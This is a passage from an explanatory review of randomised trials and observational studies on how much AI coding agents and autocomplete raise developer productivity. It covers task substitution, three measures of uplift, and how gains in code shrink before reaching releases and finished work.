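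Randomisation can't correct this, because she chose her tasks before the draw. Recruiting more developers who behave as she does wouldn't help either, because it would only narrow the interval around 5%.

The equation from METR's first trial would widen the gap further. It uses logarithms, so it averages the proportional savings on each task instead of adding up the hours. It would give a saving of about 40% for all ten tasks, but still 5% for the seven.

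Other developers were less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those. This is a more serious fault than withholding tasks beforehand, which leaves the comparison fair but limits it to an unrepresentative set of tasks. Abandoning tasks after assignment means the two groups of tasks are no longer alike. The abandoned tasks were probably those that turned out to be hard, so the average time without AI looks too short and AI's time saving looks too small. Correcting for developers' forecasts adjusts only for the difficulty they expected.

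The lower pay probably made all this worse, since someone who finds manual coding tedious has more reason to put up with it for $150 an hour than for $50. METR thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause.

Task time is also harder to measure when developers do other work while an agent runs. For example, a developer might spend 10 minutes briefing an agent on a task that would take an hour by hand, work on something else for the hour it runs, and then spend 15 minutes checking the result. The task would take 85 minutes from start to finish, 42% longer than by hand, but only 25 minutes of her own time, 58% less. METR's participants struggled to report such times and may not all have counted them the same way.

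METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time AI saved these developers. This assumes that developers know at least roughly which tasks AI would speed up, and the first trial offers some support for that. METR also says that withheld work and refusals seem to involve a minority of tasks and developers, which limits how wrong the estimates can be.

Even a lower bound on time saved would not be a lower bound on value. Some participants said that the quality of their work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed with and without AI. Others said that agents had led them to take on different kinds of tasks.

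The blogger TFD (2026) re-analysed the public data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to see how much the savings varied. TFD estimated that AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developer had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD had looked for a cut-off that would show a large contrast, so the difference may be exaggerated, but it suggests that AI tended to save more time on tasks where developers expected larger savings. The biggest saving for any one developer was 25%.

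TFD then made a rough allowance for the missing work by assuming that half of all work was missing and that this half resembled the best results in the sample. This gave a saving of about 20%, which TFD presented as a deliberately generous exercise, not a best guess. The figure is generous only if the missing tasks resemble the ones developers submitted. The developer who avoided twenty-hour tasks that AI could do in two hours was describing a saving of 90%. If half of all work were like that and AI saved 6% on the rest, the average saving would be 48%. The experiment has no data on the withheld tasks, so it can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

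### What made the results differ

| Trial | Participants and tools | Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | 95 freelancers, autocomplete | Time to write one small program | 55.8% less | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues, 2022–23 | 4,867 company developers, autocomplete | Pull requests per week | 26% more | 6% to 46% more |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 Google engineers, autocomplete and editing features | Time to extend unfamiliar code | 21% less | 40% less to 3% more |
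| METR, early 2025 | 16 open-source developers, mostly a synchronous agent | Time on their own tasks | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, late 2025, returning | 10 open-source developers, newer agents | Time on their own tasks | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, late 2025, new | 47 open-source developers, newer agents | Time on their own tasks | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Developers' familiarity with the code is an explanation that fits the early results well. AI saved the most time when people started from nothing, less when Google's engineers had to find their way around someone else's files, and none when METR's first participants worked on projects they had maintained for years. In the late-2025 results, the new recruits saved less time than the returning developers, even though some of them had smaller and newer projects. The confidence intervals are wide, so this counts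 only slightly against the explanation.

The evidence that AI coding tools help junior developers more than senior ones is weaker than the claim's popularity suggests. Cui and colleagues could compare the two groups only at Microsoft, where Copilot raised the output of junior developers by 21% to 40%, depending on the measure, and that of senior developers by 7% to 16%, a difference that could be due to chance. Being offered Copilot helped newer employees significantly more, but they were also more likely to take up the offer and to keep using it. Peng and colleagues also found larger gains among less experienced freelancers, a result just short of statistical significance. At Google, senior engineers gained slightly more, but the difference was too small to count as a finding. All three studies tested autocomplete or tools close to it, and an agent that makes larger changes may need a more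 experienced person to check them.

Task length explains little of the variation between these trials' results. Without AI, the average task took 161 minutes in Peng and colleagues' trial and 114 at Google, and METR's first participants expected theirs to take a little under two hours, yet the results ranged from a large saving to a slowdown. None of the trials timed a project lasting weeks, so they give no direct evidence about work that long. In TFD's re-analysis, the larger savings came from tasks where developers expected to save at least an hour, so those tasks can't have been very short.

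The results differ partly because the trials measured different things. Peng and colleagues timed a task that was almost all coding, while Cui and colleagues counted output over whole working weeks, which included meetings, design and review. Cui and colleagues give this as one reason for their smaller figure, and a rough calculation shows that it could explain the whole gap. If writing code takes 37% of the time behind each pull request, and AI cuts coding time by 55.8% without changing the rest, developers complete 26% more pull requests. Nobody measured that 37%, so the calculation shows only that both results can be right.

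The wider research on coding assistants also varies in what it measures. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. Averaging the trials into one number would therefore mean little, even if the tools had stayed the same.

### Trials that don't require people to give up AI

After the late-2025 experiment, METR listed six ways to continue, three of which are still experiments. The first is to run shorter, more intensive trials, perhaps for higher pay, so that developers would accept the restriction on using AI. The second is to assign each person to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop people from choosing which tasks to submit. But AI enthusiasts would be even more likely to refuse to take part, and the estimates would be less precise, because developers' general speed cancels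 out only when each person does some tasks with AI and some without. The range of times at Google shows how much noise those differences in speed add. The third is to give everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues did, but this would test work that the developers did not choose.

The other three options don't assign AI at random. One is to study records of AI use, such as transcripts of agents' work or the share of public code that agents write. Claude Code authored about 4% of commits on GitHub in early 2026. Another is to write better questionnaires. The last is to test what agents can do without human help, which is relevant to productivity but leaves out the time people spend directing and checking the agents.

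Bowley doubted that anyone could still run a proper controlled experiment now that everyone uses AI. One answer is to compare two AI models with each other, so that nobody has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of this design. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them up to eight hours of their own active time to make an AI training script run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the same performance in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

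A fixed task prevents people from withholding work, and counting active human time avoids the confusion over waiting for agents. But the figure only compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, not with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed them to 0.9 times their speed without AI, Fable 5 would make them 1.6 times as fast. The pilot can't show which is closer to the truth. The task also suits agents unusually well, because they can run the script after each change and see at once whether it got faster.

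The newest agents don't help everywhere. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an October study, compared robotics developers' work with and without a coding agent at a company on two days set aside for the trial. With the agent, they completed no more tasks, took no less time and produced no better solutions. Work with the agent was at least as good as work without it on both days for only one task, generating a large, repetitive table of movements after the developers had worked out the movements. The researchers think results depend on practice and on how well a team configures the agent for its own code, so two days may be too short to show what it can do.

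Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (December 2026) reported a randomised trial of Claude Code, the company's own product, among researchers who analyse data but are not software developers. From March, Anthropic gave two months of free access to 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents, and it surveyed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

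As at Microsoft, access only partly changed behaviour. Among researchers with access, 42% used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial may therefore understate the tool's effect on those who took it up. Six months is also a short time to finish a paper, and some of the extra projects may still become papers.

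## Why faster tasks are not the same as more valuable work

Most of the trials timed tasks set in advance. In ordinary work, people change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. The developer who fixed the date fault might now spend half an hour getting an agent to write a small program that checks every letter template for American dates. Writing it by hand would have taken two days, so she would not have bothered. Doing more of the tasks that have become faster, including some that were not worth doing before, is called *task substitution*. Because of it, the time AI saves in a week depends on whether it is measured on the work she would have done without AI or the work she did with it.

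### Three measures of the same gain

METR distinguishes three kinds of *uplift*, the factor by which AI raises speed or value. For example, a hypothetical developer works 40 hours a week, spending 12 (30%) on coding and 28 on other work, such as talking to customers and planning features. AI makes her three times as fast at coding and doesn't help with the rest.

*Uplift on old tasks* is how many times faster she could do the work she did before AI. Her 12 hours of coding now take 4, so her old week's work would take 32 hours instead of 40. The uplift is 40/32, or 1.25.

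What she does with the eight spare hours depends on how much she values extra code compared with extra planning. Suppose the value of her week follows a formula that economists call *Cobb-Douglas*:

value = (amount of coding)^0.3 × (amount of other work)^0.7

Under this formula, more code always adds value, but each extra piece adds less if the other work doesn't grow too. The split of time that produces the most value also stays the same, however fast each activity becomes. The developer therefore still spends 12 hours coding, in which she now produces what used to take 36 hours, and 28 hours on everything else.

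*Uplift in value* is how many times more valuable her week has become. She produces three times as much code and the same amount of other work, so the uplift is 3^0.3, or about 1.39.

*Uplift on new tasks* is how many times longer her current work would take without AI. The code would take 36 hours and the other work 28, a total of 64 hours instead of 40, so the uplift is 1.6.

AI has made her 25%, 39% or 60% more productive, and all three figures are correct. Asking her "How long would this have taken without AI?" gives the 60% figure, because the question is about the work she does now, which would have taken 64 hours without AI. But without AI she would not have chosen that mix of work. She could have done an equally valuable week's work in about 56 hours by writing less code and doing more of her other work. This kind of gap is one reason the technical workers in METR's 2026 survey reported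 a larger gain in speed than in value.

### Why the measures come in that order

METR shows that, under some assumptions, uplift in value is at least the uplift on old tasks and at most the uplift on new tasks. With AI, the developer could do her old week's work 1.25 times over in 40 hours. If she chooses other work, it must be at least as valuable, so her week is now worth at least 1.25 times as much. Without AI, she could produce what she produces now in 64 hours, or use that time to produce something better. A 64-hour week without AI is worth 1.6 times as much as a 40-hour one, so her present week is worth at most 1.6 times her old one.

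The same reasoning is used to measure changes in the cost of living, and METR traces it to a 1924 result by the economist Konüs. Suppose the price of chicken halves while the price of beef stays the same. Comparing the cost of last year's shopping basket at old and new prices understates how much better off shoppers are, because they can now switch from beef to chicken. Using this year's basket overstates it, because nobody would have bought so much chicken at the old price. The true gain is somewhere in between. METR applies this reasoning to tasks instead of goods, and hours instead of money.

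The proof in *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, that people divide their time in the best possible way, and that they know how much AI speeds up each task. METR's early-2025 trial gives reason to doubt the last assumption, because participants kept using AI on tasks where it slowed them down. If a developer moves hours into work that she wrongly believes AI speeds up, her uplift on new tasks could be lower than her uplift on old ones, the reverse of the order in the proof. METR also notes that people may use AI partly to learn it, that employers find it hard to reward real productivity, and that nobody has a standard way of dividing a day into tasks.

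### Work that was not worth doing before

The more AI speeds up a task, the more the three measures of uplift differ. In another of METR's examples, an engineer splits the day equally between documents and pull requests, and AI makes pull requests five times faster. Uplift is 1.67 on old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on new tasks.

The difference between time saved and value gained is largest for what METR calls *Cadillac tasks*, which people do only because AI has made them quick. The name comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which distinguishes a technology that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota from one that makes all cars cheaper. A Toyota driver who switches gets a better car, but she gains less than the full difference in price, because she had already decided that a Cadillac wasn't worth the extra money.

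*Formal Uplift*, by Cunningham and Whitfill, reports that one of them had almost never written software for his own use before Claude Code could produce a working app from a single request. He now builds personal apps in minutes that would once have taken months, but the paper describes the gain in value as modest. He could have built such apps before and chose not to, which suggests that they weren't worth months of his time.

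A small amount of this work can greatly increase reported speed. METR imagines someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so she can truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. If the website is worth only as much to her as eight hours of ordinary work, her week is worth 44 hours of work without AI, a gain of 10%.

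Cadillac tasks may still have value. The website was presumably worth at least four hours to her, since she gave up that much other work for it, but less than 120 hours, which she would not have spent on it. Its exact value between those limits can't be worked out from her hours. Cunningham suggests asking people which tasks they would do with and without AI, or seeing which tasks they drop when they have to wait or solve a tedious puzzle before each AI task.

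Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in the company's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. The fixes may have had considerable value, and customers presumably benefited, but Anthropic hadn't assigned anyone to spend four years on them. The estimate measures the time AI saved on a new task, and the fixes were probably worth less than four years of an engineer's work.

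### Estimating the gain from time shares

Economists often use a shortcut called *Hulten's theorem*, which multiplies the share of time a task takes by the percentage gain in speed. If half of a developer's work becomes 10% faster, she produces about 5% more. For small improvements like this one, it hardly matters how easily one kind of work replaces another. Cunningham calculates gains between 4.8% and 5.0% over a wide range of assumptions about this substitution.

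AI's effect on some tasks is much larger, and the gain in output then depends heavily on how easily one kind of work replaces another, which is called the *elasticity of substitution*. If a tenth of someone's work becomes five times faster, output rises by anywhere from 8.7% to 40% under the same range of assumptions. Cunningham's formula gives the following results for the developer who codes for 30% of her week and becomes three times as fast at it.

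| Elasticity of substitution | Time spent coding with AI | Uplift on old tasks | Uplift in value | Uplift on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (useful only in fixed proportions) | 12.5% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.40 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 30% | 1.25 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 56% | 1.25 | 1.60 | 2.13 |

If every feature needs a fixed amount of planning, extra code is useless without extra planning, so a developer spends less time coding and her gain stays at 1.25 times. If code can stand in for planning, for example by letting her build three versions and keep the best, she codes more and gains more. Employers could therefore learn something about how easily code can replace planning by recording how developers divide their time before and after they get AI.

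For large speed-ups, a version of Hulten's theorem multiplies the time share by the logarithm of the speed-up. It is accurate when people keep dividing their time as before, as they do when the elasticity is 1. For the developer it gives 0.3 × ln 3 = 0.33, a gain by a factor of e^0.33 = 1.39. It fails for Cadillac tasks because they took up almost none of her time before AI, so the theorem gives them almost no value, however much they turn out to be worth.

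METR also questions a 2025 estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that the Claude chatbot raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory calculated that people used Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it made those tasks five times faster, which gives 0.11 × ln 5, or about 0.17. METR thinks this is probably too high, though it might look cautious because the time shares come from work as people did it before AI. The calculation applies the fivefold gain to a whole category of work, such as translation. Claude may well translate a paragraph five times faster than a person, but the paragraphs people choose to give it aren't typical of everything a translator does.

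### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

The amount of code that Anthropic's typical engineer merges per day has risen eightfold since 2024. Lines of code per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024, so the choice of baseline year within that period matters little. The eightfold figure measures the change in the amount of one kind of work, not any of the three uplifts.

In July 2026, Kwa used the figure to estimate how much more valuable a researcher's work had become. He assumed that Anthropic's researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helped with nothing else, and that a new line of code was as good as an old one. Under a Cobb-Douglas model, the value of their work rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

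This result barely depends on the elasticity of substitution. Kwa starts from how much code people produced, not how fast they produced it, and different combinations of speed and time spent coding could have led to the same eightfold increase. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers would have to be 23 times as fast at coding and spend only 17% of their time on it, which frees many hours for other work. With an elasticity of 2, they would be 4.8 times as fast and spend 83% of their time coding. The uplift in value is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. The two are so close partly by coincidence, because the elasticity has almost no effect on the uplift when output rises by a factor near 7.4 (e²).

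The assumption about coding time matters much more. Kwa assumed researchers spent half their time coding because that was roughly the median answer from people he asked, and he was unsure of it. The same formula gives 1.87 if they spent 30% of their time coding and 4.29 if they spent 70%.

Kwa then assumed that AI speeds up routine code much more than difficult, important code, and got an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. The range falls to 1.84 to 2.08 if AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same functions, a rough figure from METR's early-2025 trial. He doubted that wordiness could explain much of the recent growth, because code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, to 8 times by mid-2026 without the models becoming noticeably wordier. His central estimate was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone.

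Others at METR disagreed. Nate Rush thought a twofold gain was plausible for a single researcher but that Kwa had drawn too much from one measure. Rush argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic's output of real code has grown closer to 2.5 times than eight times. Kwa's basic formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush was also more worried about who counts as a contributor, since Anthropic's average covers anyone who wrote code in the previous twelve months.

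Kwa replied in part that his model already assigns diminishing value to additional code. That works only if researchers stop coding when their time would be better spent elsewhere, and Kwa conceded that they may not, because coding with an agent can be fun. The model infers the value of code from the time people choose to spend on it, so it would count hours spent coding for pleasure as valuable work.

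In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without AI. The question asked about projects they would have worked on anyway, which is close to asking about the productivity gain on old tasks and should produce a low number. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the work they do now instead. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for estimates from employees who understand the different kinds of productivity gain, adjusted for low-value tasks they would not otherwise have done.

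Other evidence suggests that the gain isn't only in the amount of code. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that each of the company's salespeople was also closing more sales, and that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Sales are a more direct measure of value than lines of code, though Anthropic's products may also have become easier to sell. The same study found that human attention now limits what agents can produce, which suggests that code and human judgement don't easily replace each other.

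A company's progress can rise by less than its researchers' output, because AI research also needs computing power. Kwa cites a rule of thumb in which a 2.83x uplift for every researcher speeds up research as a whole by only 1.77x. This may be why Anthropic reported in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's pace of progress.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, a figure they called subjective. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports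 that one benchmark-based estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

In informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Task substitution can explain part of the difference between 12 and 2. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. Such an experiment may well be worth doing if it takes an hour, but counting it as two days saved exaggerates the gain.

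### The hours behind OpenAI's Codex

Epoch AI tried to measure the productivity gain by examining finished code instead of asking people. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to write by hand each pull request that 41 core contributors had merged into OpenAI's public Codex project. For each pull request, it took the middle estimate and divided the hours equally among the days on which the contributor had made commits for it.

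In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, which no one could do unaided in a day. The share was 0.7% in the third quarter of 2025, when Epoch had data for 422 days. It was 2.0% in the second quarter of 2025, but that figure is less reliable because it rests on only 101 days.

The method can overstate the hours worked on some days. If an engineer works on a change for three days but commits only on the last, all the hours are counted on that day. This alone would explain the increase only if contributors had begun to commit less often. The three AI models' estimates are also rough. On the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest, though the models ranked changes by size in largely the same order.

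Epoch's estimates are only an upper bound on the time saved because they measure the speedup on new tasks. The models estimated how long it would take to reproduce by hand the exact changes that engineers merged. Suppose an engineer spends six hours on ordinary features, working 1.5 times as fast as by hand, and two hours on an internal tool that would otherwise have taken 15. Epoch's method would credit her with 9 + 15 = 24 hours of work in an eight-hour day, three times her unaided speed. She could have spent those two hours producing three hours' worth of features, so the tool is presumably worth at least three hours to her. If it is worth only that, her day is worth 9 + 3 = 12 hours of unaided work, or 1.5 times an unaided day.

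Epoch adapted its method from METR (2026), which had used an AI model to estimate the time saved in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff. The estimates ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times, and METR treats them as a soft upper bound too. METR also examined eight pull requests by one staff member and found that the equivalent of three and a half, accounting for about 47% of the estimated hours, would not have existed without AI. One person is too small a sample to generalise from, but nearly half of that person's apparent saving was on work they did only because AI made it quick enough.

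## How much of the extra code becomes shipped software

A company can use AI to write more code without shipping more software. In the date-fix example, a colleague had to read the twelve lines before the change could be merged, and the customer saw no difference until version 4.2 came out. Two large studies from 2026 measured *pass-through*, the share of a gain at one stage of production that appears at the next. Demirer and colleagues followed individual developers on GitHub from lines of code to releases, and Chen and Stratton followed companies from lines of code to finished work. Both studies found that most of the gain disappears before the last stage.

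### From lines of code to releases on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues first had to find out when each developer started using AI. Microsoft gave them records of Copilot subscriptions and use. The researchers identified Claude Code users by a file named CLAUDE.md, which the program reads for instructions, and Codex users by the label Codex puts on its branches. About 14,000 of the developers started using autocomplete in 2022. In 2025, about 17,000 started using Claude Code, 5,000 Copilot's synchronous agent, 41,000 Codex and 57,000 GitHub's asynchronous agent. Some developers are in more than one group.

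People often try a new tool during a busy spell, so the researchers matched each adopter with a developer from the year before who had opened a pull request on the same date (or in the same week, for the two tools they identified from Copilot records). Among those developers, they chose the one whose number of commits over the previous eleven weeks was closest to the adopter's. They then divided each person's weekly output by that person's earlier average and compared how much the two had changed. Their main estimates are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because output jumped in the first weeks as people experimented and then settled.

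The table gives the increases in weekly output.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,628% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 179% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 148% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 53% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | no estimate | 30% |

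In the paper's headline figures, which are rounded and cumulative, commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% when developers add synchronous agents and 180% when they also add asynchronous ones. By comparison, developers work on 50% more projects and issue 30% more releases. A project here is any repository that a developer changed during the week, so the 50% increase does not mean 50% more finished products.

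The totals add up effects from different people at different times. The autocomplete users adopted their tools in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, and the researchers did not observe anyone going from no AI to all three tools. They also did not separately estimate what asynchronous agents add to releases, because a release belongs to a whole repository and they could not tell whose commits had led to it.

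The gain doesn't shrink at every step. Asynchronous agents raised pull requests by more than commits, as expected of tools designed to open them. Results also varied by tool. Adopters of Claude Code made 199% more commits and 29% more releases. Adopters of Copilot's synchronous agent made 43% more commits, and neither they nor Codex adopters had a detectable rise in releases. The comparison can't show whether Claude Code is the better tool or attracted developers who would have gained more from any tool.

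### How far the GitHub estimates can be trusted

The main check on how much busy spells add to the measured gains used two tools without AI: GitHub Pro, a paid plan with extra features for working together, and Docker, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The researchers could identify Docker adopters by a file, as they did with Claude Code. Both groups of adopters had a burst of activity that faded within about five weeks. In the long run, GitHub Pro users made 14% more commits, which could be chance, and Docker users made 23% more. Docker itself may help developers, so 23% is the most that busy spells could plausibly add to the results. Subtracting it from the 109% gain for synchronous agents leaves 86%.

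The same subtraction leaves a much smaller effect on releases. Docker adopters made 12% more releases, so only about 8 points of the 20% increase with synchronous agents exceed the increase with a non-AI tool. None of the 10% increase with autocomplete does. Lines of code rose 228% with autocomplete, but they also rose 183% with Docker and 179% with GitHub Pro. The paper describes the effects of the non-AI tools as much smaller at every stage, which is true compared with the effect of agents on commits, but not compared with the effects of autocomplete. The case that autocomplete raised output therefore depends more on the company trials by Cui and colleagues, which found 26% more pull requests, than on this study's 11%.

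The evidence for agents is better. Adopters and their counterparts had similar trends before adoption, and the gains did not fade over 30 weeks. Among the first developers to take up Claude Code, the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Among the first users of autocomplete, whose model did not change that year, the effect stayed flat. A burst of enthusiasm at adoption would not follow the dates of model releases.

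Wordy AI code inflates the number of lines and files more than the number of commits. Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller commits, since the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

A more important caution is that the percentages average each developer's own gain, which can overstate the growth in total output. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Demirer and colleagues report the first kind of figure. With synchronous agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. When the researchers instead measured growth in the total output of each tenth of developers, the tenth who committed most made only 12% more commits, and the tenth who released most often released no more than before.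 Very active developers produce a large part of all code, so total output probably rose by much less than the headline figures.

The release count could also understate the true gain for other reasons. The method divides by an average from before adoption, so it drops everyone who had no release in those weeks, leaving only 2,800 of the 17,000 Claude Code adopters. This excludes people who published their first program thanks to AI, the change that enthusiasts most often describe. The measure also records only how many of a developer's recent projects had a release in a given week, whoever issued it, so two releases of the same project in one week count once.

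All of this is about public code, and most commercial software is in private repositories. In GitHub's internal data for November 2025, only 24% of people who used its asynchronous agent left a public trace, though the researchers could see 73% of those people's use. A release also doesn't show that anyone wants the software. In the app stores the same paper examined, the number of new apps multiplied but their total use did not.

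### Inside 718 companies

Chen and Stratton studied private code, which GitHub's public records miss. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software shows firms what their engineers are working on. The August 2026 version of the paper covers about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. It combines the firms' code with their calendars and records from Jira, an issue tracker. A resolved issue usually means that the code is in use, so they could follow work from the first line of code to the finished product.

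Chen and Stratton argue that the dates on which firms adopted AI were partly accidental, because the security checks, legal approval and small pilots involved in buying software take much longer in some firms than in others. That is plausible, but a firm that expects to grow may push its approvals through faster.

With AI assistants, which suggest code or answer questions in a chat, lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. Agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, and all three increases were significant.

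The numbers of resolved issues and completed *epics*, Jira's name for whole features or projects, rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were small enough to be due to chance. The estimates ruled out an increase in output of more than 12%. These counts would miss some growth in output if AI had led engineers to take on bigger issues, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long each issue would take an engineer to resolve. The average predicted time did not change.

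Employment did not change detectably either. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff. For engineers, they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so an average loss of 27 engineers from a department of 200 would still fit the data. Even with flat output, firms could have gained from faster coding by cutting staff to lower costs, but the employment figures make large cuts unlikely, at least up to March 2026.

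The extra code was delayed in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. Extra pull requests alone would explain the longer waits, but the increase in revisions suggests that the code was also worse. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI affects both the quantity and the quality of code.

*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a revision that the economists Chen and Stratton dated 14 November. It covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. With agents, lines of code rise by 44%, pull requests by 35.7% and resolved issues by 13.7%, though Chen and Stratton call the last estimate borderline. The effect of the older assistants on resolved issues is still about zero.

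The new estimate is above the 12% that the August version ruled out, so the paper no longer supports the claim that agents add nothing to finished work. The five extra months of data include newer agents, and the set of firms is different. Either difference could explain the higher estimate, as could chance, because an estimate that is only just significant can easily change again.

The evidence that code review has slowed remains strong. The time from opening a pull request to its approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer and the review itself each took nearly 60% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%.

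Factors other than review may also help explain the gap between code and finished work. Jellyfish suggested several in a January 2026 post, when a preliminary version of the study had found no significant increase in features shipped. Engineers may spend the time they save on more testing or on tidying old code, cautious companies may use AI mainly on minor maintenance, and the benefits may take time to appear. A count of resolved issues would mostly miss extra tests and tidier code, so some real gains may be uncounted. It would include maintenance such as bug fixes. Jellyfish also said in the post that pull requests were moving through faster, but later versions of the study found the opposite for agents.

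### The weak-link model

Economists say production has *weak links* when its steps depend on one another, so that the slowest step limits total output. In the invoicing company, an agent might now produce five fixes a day instead of one. If the only colleague who knows that part of the code can review two a day, the company gets only two.

Real work is less rigid than this. A reviewer can read a little faster, and a well-tested change needs less reading. Demirer and colleagues allow for this with a formula for how much output rises at one stage when the stage before it produces more and human effort stays the same:

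G = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the factor by which the earlier stage's output has grown, and G is the factor by which the later stage's output grows as a result. θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the earlier stage's output in the later one. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily extra code can replace human effort such as review. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3.

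In a process with only two equally weighted inputs, code and review, θ is 0.5. If code doubles and review stays the same, A^ρ is 2^−3, or 0.125. The bracket is then 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and raising it to the power −1/3 gives 1.21, so doubling the code produces 21% more software.

If the amount of code grows without limit, A^ρ shrinks to zero and the bracket to 0.5, which gives 1.26. More code alone can therefore raise output by at most 26%, and the first doubling already achieves most of that. After that, more review would raise output further than more code. Doubling the review effort as well would take output from 1.21 to 2 times its original level, a rise of 65%.

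The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With equal weights, unlimited code would raise output by 26% at an elasticity of 0.25, double it at 0.5 and multiply it by eight at 0.75. At an elasticity of 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

The paper's own model has six stages, from lines of code to releases, and each requires human effort. Demirer and colleagues chose the values of the weight θ and the elasticity σ that best reproduced the autocomplete results. They used autocomplete because it helps only with writing lines, so any increase at later stages must come from those extra lines passing through. The best fit was θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. They then applied these values to synchronous agents, assuming that the agents also only wrote lines. The formula gives the following increases.

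| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Synchronous agents, measured | Synchronous agents, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

With these values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%, because the gain has to pass through five human stages. Synchronous agents raised releases by about twice that much, and they raised files, commits and pull requests by roughly three times what the model predicts. Demirer and colleagues take this as a sign that agents also help with the stages after the code is written.

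The elasticity of 0.25 is much less certain than the general pattern. It comes from fitting two parameters to five data points and assumes that every stage works the same way. It also depends on the autocomplete results, which are similar to the results for Docker, a tool with no AI. The formula also holds human effort fixed at each stage, but real teams can move people from coding to review.

Task substitution could also explain why commits have risen much faster than releases. Many of the small tools that people write only because AI has made them quick to make never need a release, so the gap would appear even if nobody had to wait for a reviewer. The GitHub data can't distinguish this explanation from review delays. Chen and Stratton's data can, at least partly, because pull requests waited longer and needed more revisions at the firms that adopted agents.

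### Why the coding gains differ

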